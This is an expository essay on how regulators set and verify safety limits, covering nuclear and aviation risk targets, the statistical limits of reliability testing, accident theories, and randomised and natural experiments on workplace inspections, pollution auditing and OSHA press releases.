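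American nuclear regulators instead compared the risk from reactors with the other risks people face. Under the safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Industry commenters had wanted 1%. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal allowed an added risk of roughly one in two million a year. The NRC has used these goals, which were never binding on plants, mainly to decide whether a new requirement is worth imposing on plants that already have licences.

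Aviation's figure of one in a billion started with Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large airliners, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 system failures that could destroy it, and shared the allowance equally, leaving one per billion hours for each. The FAA still uses that figure at the top of a scale of severity:

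| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

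The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the FAA stresses that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. If an airliner type flies 300 million hours over its life, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average, but 100 such conditions would together destroy 30 aircraft. Most conditions are presumably well inside the limit, but a fleet could still meet the numerical standard and lose aircraft.

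The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. It generally forbids any design in which one failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also does not ask for the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake, because it does not think anyone can calculate it.

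### The case for stopping short of zero

When HSE launched its 2001 document, Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw it, said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated" (EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*). The only way to remove all the risk of mining is to close the mines. HSE gives the example of electricity, which carries a risk of death of around one in a million a year for people in Britain but saves many more lives by powering lighting, heating and life-support machines.

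Another argument against requiring the guard is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. The £2 million guard would cost £25 million for each death it prevented. Spending £2 million on precautions that prevent a death for £1 million would save two people. This is a good argument for a government dividing up a fixed safety budget. It is weaker when a private company makes the decision, because a company excused from buying the guard keeps the money.

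Some people can also face a much higher risk than the average. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning was 1 in 1,510,000 across the British population, already below HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk. These violations caused part of the harm, and inspectors could stop them.

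HSE recognises that each simple way of setting a limit has a flaw. If a regulator only balances costs against benefits, it sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person, and it ignores people who think some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Fixed limits for everyone avoid this, but they tend to lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would mean making furniture factories as clean as medicine factories. HSE therefore sets fixed upper limits on risk, weighs costs against benefits below them, and applies good practice throughout. This seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves much to the regulator's judgment.

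All of this assumes that someone can estimate the risk, which critics of nuclear power have disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) pointed to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and the same owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, but later calculations reduced this to twice as likely. The group opposes relaxing nuclear regulation, so it had reason to pick striking cases. But a correction that large makes it hard to justify using such estimates to decide whether a plant meets a target of one in two million.

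### What a clean test record can prove

One might hope to settle such disputes by running the system and counting its failures. Suppose that a machine has the same chance p of failing in every hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

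e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

A test programme of 3,000 flight hours with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, a million times higher than aviation's target of one per billion hours. To bring the bound down to that target, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would take 342 years. If a single failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 billion hours instead.

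The difficulty is worst for software, which does not wear out and fails only because of mistakes already in it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, looks for ways around this difficulty. It uses a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

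Programmers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

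Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even a test that found no shared failures would not justify the assumption, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably get through a century of testing without doing so.

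Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough on average. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception is little help to aircraft makers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by examining what an assessor could show by combining tests, past experience and evidence of good engineering. The combination supports stronger claims than any one source, but they thought it would often fall short of the required dependability by several orders of magnitude. Society could then use the system with limited confidence, do without it, or openly accept a looser requirement, at least at first. They regarded this choice as a political decision about acceptable risk,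 which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate enormous amounts of testing, but there were now doubts about whether the simulator was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with engineers who wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether, and with readers who cited the impossibility of proving a one-in-a-billion probability of failure to defend existing certification practice. They replied that the two groups were disagreeing about which practices make accidents rarer, a question about probabilities that neither could answer without evidence. Little such evidence existed, and nobody was even recording how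 often a software property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

Regulators have mostly responded by checking how developers build the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", disciplined methods for writing requirements, reviewing designs and checking that the code matches them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. An inspector can verify that a developer followed the prescribed methods. Littlewood and Strigini observed that this is some evidence that the software has no bugs, but it doesn't yield a failure rate.

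Even the 3/n rule is too generous if the tests resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes a calculation for a sceptical assessor who is unsure whether the tests are independent. The assessor's confidence rises as clean results come in, peaks, and then falls towards zero, because a longer perfect run makes it look more likely that the tests keep checking the same thing.

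Developers of self-driving cars can partly make up for thin safety evidence by deploying their cars in stages, an approach that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) credits to Bishop and colleagues. At each stage, the company claims only that the next limited period will probably be free of failures. Each stage without a failure justifies a somewhat stronger claim about the next. This keeps the total risk low while evidence accumulates, but the evidence comes from real roads, so passengers and bystanders bear the risk of the early stages.

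### Hazards outside the rules

Testing does not protect against hazards that the testers leave out, and the law does not require them to think of every hazard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, since a duty to address every conceivable hazard would be a large and mostly useless burden.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that unforeseen accidents are inevitable in some industries. He singled out systems with complex interactions, whose parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. If such a system is also tightly coupled, with little time or slack between one event and the next, a small combination of faults can become a disaster before anyone understands it.

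His leading example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply was blocked because somebody had left its valves shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

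An inspector could have found the shut valves, but no inspector can check every possible combination of failures. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible sets of three. Perrow also distrusted the usual remedy of adding safety devices, since each one creates new interactions. He thought that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, that tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and that no organisation can provide both. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power but thought airlines and chemical plants were worth keeping and improving.

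Perrow's theory is hard to test because he never gave a rate. An accident that is bound to happen eventually might happen every ten years or every ten thousand. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that the theory fits very few accidents, and doubted that it fits even Three Mile Island. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misread the water level, as later happened at Three Mile Island, but there was no serious damage. The crew at Three Mile Island never received a warning about the incident. If Hopkins is right, the decisive fault was in how the industry shared incident reports, which a regulator can fix without foreseeing every combination of failures.

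A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations with complex, tightly coupled systems had so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, rank governed routine work, but during intense flying, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the crews switched between central control and improvisation as conditions changed. They also trained constantly, checked each other's work and treated reported mistakes as useful information.

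Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the weapons' good safety record to support the Berkeley group, but he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and a wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin sent the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters running to their aircraft. Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow. But none of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear explosion, so the record does not refute the Berkeley group's theory either.

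Power's objection to auditing paperwork applies to the Berkeley findings, which makes them hard for inspectors to use. An inspector cannot tell from a training log whether a junior sailor would speak up.

René Amalberti, a French physician who studied human error in aviation, described the problems particular to very safe industries in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001). He discussed systems with fewer than about one disaster per 100,000 or even per million operations, such as scheduled airlines and nuclear power. Accidents in more dangerous industries follow from obvious breakdowns and serious errors, so investigators can find the cause and regulators can write a rule against it. In very safe industries, the next disaster tends to combine events that each looked harmless, and few of the many incident reports resemble it. Regulators keep adding rules and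 seldom remove any, because nobody can tell which ones are keeping the system safe. Amalberti also warned against trying to eliminate every small error, since operators learn to recover from mistakes by making some.

He expected safety in such systems to level off, which was too pessimistic, at least for airlines, whose accident rates have kept falling. His point about evidence has held up better. The safer an industry becomes, the less its regulator can learn from counting accidents, and the harder it is to tell whether a given inspection does any good.

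Scheduled air travel has become remarkably safe, which is puzzling if nobody can test for a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood was already asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met that required failure rate. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, credits the safety of flying mostly to long service experience with designs that change slowly, and much less to the tests and calculations that regulators review before an aircraft enters service.

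Downer argues that every test rests on beliefs about which conditions matter, and that a belief can be reasonable, well tested and false. In 1988 a large section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Engineers had expected any crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. After such an accident engineers correct the belief, and the correction protects thousands of similar aircraft. Manufacturers who kept changing the basic design would lose much of that benefit.

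The arithmetic of testing supports him. If an aircraft type has flown 300 million hours without a particular failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate is one in 100 million hours. This is 100,000 times tighter than the bound a 3,000-hour test programme can give, but still ten times the target rate. Concorde, for which British regulators first derived the target, had flown only a little over 200,000 hours when one crashed near Paris in 2000. It had had no fatal crashes until then, but that record ruled out only rates above about one in 70,000 hours. The FAA justifies keeping the Concorde-era numbers by pointing to aircraft's safety record in service, and it lets manufacturers cite experience with comparable aircraft as evidence that new equipment works.

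It is less clear how much of aviation's safety is due to regulation. Regulators require airlines to report failures, and they order repairs across whole fleets. Manufacturers must certify every change, which gives them a reason to make fewer. Without these rules, airlines and manufacturers would learn much less from service experience. That experience can also mislead them when an old design gets a new part, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. Downer is probably right that certification alone could not have made flying this safe, but his evidence does not show that airlines and manufacturers would have learned as much without being forced to keep records and disclose failures.

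The argument is much less comforting for industries that cannot build up experience in the same way. Ten reactors of a new design, running for 40 years without a serious accident, would provide 400 reactor-years of evidence. By the same 3/n rule, that would show only that serious accidents happen less than about once in 130 reactor-years. Downer therefore doubts that anyone can know that a reactor is as safe as its regulators require, since engineers would have to learn what they had missed from accidents that society cannot accept.

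## Randomised experiments on inspections and auditors

The effect of inspection is easiest to measure when the harm is common. Workers get hurt and chimneys emit smoke all the time, so researchers can compare inspected sites with uninspected ones and see a difference within a few years. But the comparison can mislead, because inspectors often visit a workplace just after somebody has been hurt there, and so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. A randomised experiment avoids both problems by choosing at random which sites inspectors visit.

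### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared how injuries changed over time at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 controls from the same industries and regions. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees.

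Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the controls, and their cost fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The study is good evidence that the inspections helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers found some evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period they examined.

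They measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims, which cover an injured worker's medical bills and part of their lost wages. Employers must also keep injury logs for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, but inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to keep better ones. An inspection can therefore make recorded injuries rise while real injuries fall. Levine (2012), who presented the study to a House subcommittee, gave an example from the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Inspections do not change the incentives for recording compensation claims in this way.

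The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls. Employment, payroll and sales did not differ detectably either. The evidence is fairly strong for employment, where the confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.5%, but much weaker for sales, where the interval runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

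The U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate" and did not count the study as a randomised experiment. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn for inspection but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to find similar firms as controls. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip drawn firms, and a few of the skipped firms may have ended up among the controls. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

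### The federal inspection lottery

OSHA's own inspection programme came closer to a true experiment. Every year the agency listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates and sent the lists to its 81 area offices. If an office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones it would visit. Employers did not learn they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

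The same three researchers used this lottery to study 13,251 workplaces listed between 2001 and 2010, and published their analysis plan in advance. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarises the main planned result in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Over the year of the inspection and the next three years, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. Because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it chose, this implies a reduction of 4%, or 0.8 injuries, per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

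In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference probably arises because OSHA later inspected some of the control workplaces. By the end of the fourth year after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces it chose and 28% of the others, according to the paper's appendix. If a gap of about 50 percentage points in inspections reduced injuries by 3%, one inspection would reduce them by about 6%. The longer period and the choice of statistical model may account for the rest. The close match between 9% nationally and 9.4% in California is therefore less impressive than it looks, though both studies found that inspections reduced injuries.

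This study had to rely on injury data that employers reported themselves, which the California study had avoided. An inspection might lead employers to keep fuller records, or to hide injuries so that OSHA would not come back. The researchers therefore counted only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which employers are less likely to leave out. They also repeated the analysis without workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping.

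Even the smaller estimate suggests that the inspections were worth what they cost the government. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, while the researchers estimated that a serious injury costs society about $53,500 in 2018 dollars. Preventing 0.8 injuries would save society about $43,000, although employers also had to pay to fix the hazards.

OSHA might have prevented even more injuries by inspecting different workplaces. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and calculated that sending inspectors there could have prevented up to twice as many. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. OSHA's lists relied on past injury rates, and the researchers point out that a workplace with a bad record may no longer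 be especially dangerous. The gains are calculated from past data, so a trial of the new targeting could find smaller ones.

### Changing how auditors are paid in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat would report more honestly if the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants there must hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

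The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
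- Engineers from independent colleges backchecked 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced backchecks at some plants still under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings.

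Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread). For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30, so many would still have been far over it.

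Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The Board's penalties help explain this, because an honest audit put the worst polluters at much greater risk of punishment than other plants. When the Board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit.

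A few extremely high readings in the control group also increased the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine. They estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive.

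The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Without backchecks, for instance, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. In the longer run, backcheckers might start to collude with auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss.

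### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The same researchers also tested whether the Board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) followed 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. Each morning, new teams of one recently retired scientist and one serving engineer received a random list of plants to visit. Plants in the programme were inspected an average of 3.24 times a year, compared with 1.40 times for control plants.

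The extra visits more than doubled the number of citations for pollution violations but hardly increased the number of plants that the Board closed or otherwise severely punished. The share of pollution readings within the limits rose by 3.6 percentage points from 61%. If the visits had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Average pollution fell by 0.105 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Any improvement came mostly from plants close to the limit.

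The researchers' explanation is that random visits missed the worst polluters. In the first year, inspectors found 35 plants at more than five times the limit in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the control group. The Board seemed to already know about most of these plants, and it reserved its harsh penalties for them. In the final version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that when the Board chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. They estimated that inspections the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the experiment and did not run a trial comparing targeted visits with random ones.

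Poor targeting may not be the only reason for the weak result. Managers at plants in the programme recalled only 0.71 more visits in 2010 than managers at control plants did, less than half the true difference, and inspections they did not notice could not deter them. Inspectors also often left without measuring anything. The programme raised the share of plants with any pollution reading over nearly two years from 38% to about 59%, so around four in ten had none despite the additional visits.

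The experiment also does not rule out an effect as large as that of the audit reform. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on average pollution runs from a fall of about 0.27 standard deviations to a rise of 0.06. At plants that received the extra inspections, adding the audit reform had no detectable effect on pollution. The researchers found this puzzling, and suggested that there may have been too few extreme polluters among those plants or that the Board may have learned nothing from the audits that its inspectors had not already found. The 0.21 reduction from the audit experiment therefore applies only to plants without extra inspections.

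### Continuous monitoring in Surat

Continuous monitors seem to solve some of these problems because they record a plant's emissions even when no inspector is there. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, tested them in Surat, a textile city in Gujarat. Out of 373 plants, they mainly compared 141 randomly assigned to install monitors early with 139 due to install them later.

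Nearly all the early plants that stayed open sent their readings to the Board. Each week, the Board texted and emailed the plants with the highest emissions. Plants that were still among them the next week received a letter, then a meeting, and finally a visit from inspectors.

The monitors had no detectable effect on emissions or compliance. At the end of the trial, particulate emissions at the early plants were about 20 milligrams per cubic metre lower than at the other group's plants. The average across both groups was 185. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 76 lower to 37 higher, so the trial could have missed a large reduction.

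The Board could not punish a plant for its monitor readings. It still had to send someone to take a sample by hand, and those visits began only a few months before the final survey. EPIC's *Polluting Plant Strategically Reduces Emissions When Being Tested* (2018) describes a plant that cut its emissions during such a test. The samples taken by hand averaged 111 milligrams, below the limit of 150.

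Emissions also fell sharply at the control plants, 40% of which had already installed monitors, though none sent data to the Board. EPIC India, a research institute, suggests that these plants may have cleaned up early because they expected the Board to see their emissions soon. If so, the trial understated the effect of monitoring.

The monitors could also give false readings if they were set up badly, and letting plants calibrate their own monitors created much the same problem as letting them choose their own auditors. In 2017 the Board found that monitors calibrated by the plants gave consistently lower readings than earlier inspections suggested they should. Independent calibration showed that true emissions were much higher.

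The Board later used the monitors for India's first pilot emissions market, in which plants need permits for the particulates they emit and face penalties if they emit more than their permits allow. The market attached direct financial consequences to the readings, which the monitoring trial had not done. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate randomised trial of the market.

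### Why some checks worked better than others

Random inspections reduced injuries in the United States but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that OSHA chose from workplaces that had already reported high injury rates, and Cal/OSHA chose from hazardous industries. The extra inspections in Gujarat also went to high-risk plants, but few of these were extreme violators, the only ones the Board punished severely.

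Employers also gain more from preventing injuries than factories do from cleaning up their wastewater. Levine estimated that a random inspection in California saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that is a rough estimate of indirect costs such as lost production, but some of the saving is real. An employer may therefore fix a hazard once an inspector points it out, even if the fine is small. A polluting plant mostly harms other people, so it has little reason to pay for treatment unless it expects a penalty.

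The two Gujarat experiments are harder to reconcile. The dirtiest plants cleaned up once the auditors had better incentives, but honest audits should have added little if the Board already knew which plants were the worst. The Board probably knew only some of the worst plants. The 2018 study concluded that its information on pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Auditors were also supposed to measure a full set of pollutants at every visit, whereas inspectors often measured nothing. On this reading, the audit reform worked because it gave the Board reliable measurements of plants that it was willing to punish. The monitoring trial fits this explanation, since it supplied far more measurements but no direct penalties.

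### Harms too rare for a trial

All these experiments measured harms that happen often enough to count. The same method would fail for a rare disaster. Suppose that a type of plant has a deadly explosion once in every 10,000 years of operation, and that inspection halves the risk. For a trial with two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of explosions expected in the uninspected group would have to be about

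(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

At one explosion per 10,000 plant-years, that requires 470,000 plant-years in each group, or 94,000 plants followed for five years. The federal OSHA study followed 13,251 workplaces. A sample of that size would have about seven explosions at most over five years, which is too few to show whether inspections helped.

Researchers could count smaller accidents instead, but they would have to assume that whatever prevents those also prevents disasters. An inspector who gets a factory to put guards on its machines may do nothing about a corroded pipe that could cause an explosion. None of these experiments tested whether disasters become less likely when smaller accidents do.

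The trials also leave out most of any deterrent effect. The controls knew an inspector might visit them too, so the comparison measures the effect of additional inspections and captures little of the effect of having inspectors at all. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. If the threat of inspection makes the rest even slightly safer, the total benefit could be much larger than these studies found. To detect it, researchers need to study workplaces that inspectors did not visit, such as those near a firm whose violations OSHA has announced in a press release.

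## What happened when violations were published and monitoring days were known

Governments rarely let researchers decide at random which violations to announce, so economists who study publicity usually rely on natural experiments. These compare similar groups that were treated differently because of a rule, a cutoff or a coincidence of timing that the researcher did not set. Suppose one county starts publishing inspection results and accidents there fall by 15%, while accidents in a neighbouring county that publishes nothing fall by 10%. The difference suggests that publication accounted for about 5 percentage points of the drop in the first county.

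The subtraction is valid only if accidents in both counties would have fallen at the same rate had neither published anything. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether accidents in the two counties rose and fell together in earlier years, and whether the same method produces an "effect" in places where nothing changed.

### OSHA's press releases

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in three. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who took over the agency later that year, called the policy "regulation by shaming". The Southeast region already had a similar rule. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local paper ran the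 story the same day.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020), a Duke University economist who also worked on the study of OSHA's inspection lottery, used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one firm affected others nearby. A firm fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of firms on either side of the cutoff. He assumed that any effect of the fine itself on neighbours would change only gradually with its size, so he attributed any sudden change at the cutoff to the press release.

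The comparison would fail if firms or inspectors could push a fine to one side of the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the rule to the public, and its officials said that inspectors calculated fines by a fixed method without considering publicity. In the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson found that fines did not bunch on either side of the cutoff and that firms just above it resembled firms just below it in other respects. A press release could also have changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, for example by encouraging workers to complain, so he measured compliance only at inspections that no accident or complaint had triggered.

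Over the next three years, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of a publicised firm. OSHA also had to investigate fewer deaths and serious accidents at these workplaces. The effect weakened with distance, but Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that it was still present 50 kilometres away.

Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He explained the calculation to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there were down by about 30%. An older study had found that an ordinary inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. One release is therefore worth roughly

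311 × 30% ÷ 48% ≈ 194

inspections, and the small gap between 194 and 210 is probably due to rounding.

The figure is much less certain than the finding that press releases helped. Johnson's 2017 draft put it at "at least 40", while using the older study's lower estimate of an inspection's effect, 28%, would raise it to about 333. For a press release, the calculation includes the effect on neighbours, but for an inspection it includes only the effect on the workplace inspected, although neighbours may hear about inspections too. Press releases also cannot replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to announce until an inspector has found serious violations.

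The evidence also comes from an unusual group of firms, since only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the cutoff. Regional offices followed the rule loosely. Some skipped a press release because the paperwork arrived late, and some publicised a smaller fine because the hazard was new. As a result, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 25 to 30 percentage points.

### Why the neighbours improved

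Managers who read about a competitor's fine might improve safety because they infer that OSHA inspects more often than they had thought, or because they are reminded that a rule exists. They may also worry about how workers and customers would react to a similar story about their own firm.

Johnson tested the last explanation by comparing places with strong and weak unions. Workers with a strong union can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay for dangerous work. He measured union strength by the share of each county's workers who belonged to a union, and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which stops unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. By either measure, employers improved only where unions were strong. In those places, even employers without a union improved.

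This is good evidence that employers feared their workers' response, because a reminder about the rules should have worked everywhere. It does not completely rule out fear of OSHA, since unions may help workers report hazards, which makes an inspection more likely. Customers sometimes react as well. Duke's Sanford School describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

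Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect injury rates for anyone to credit a press release with changing them. The cutoff design largely answers this objection, because most of those things should be the same on both sides of the cutoff. Foulke's other criticism is harder to dismiss. A firm with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine never appears in a press release, so a policy of publicizing only large fines may miss some badly run workplaces.

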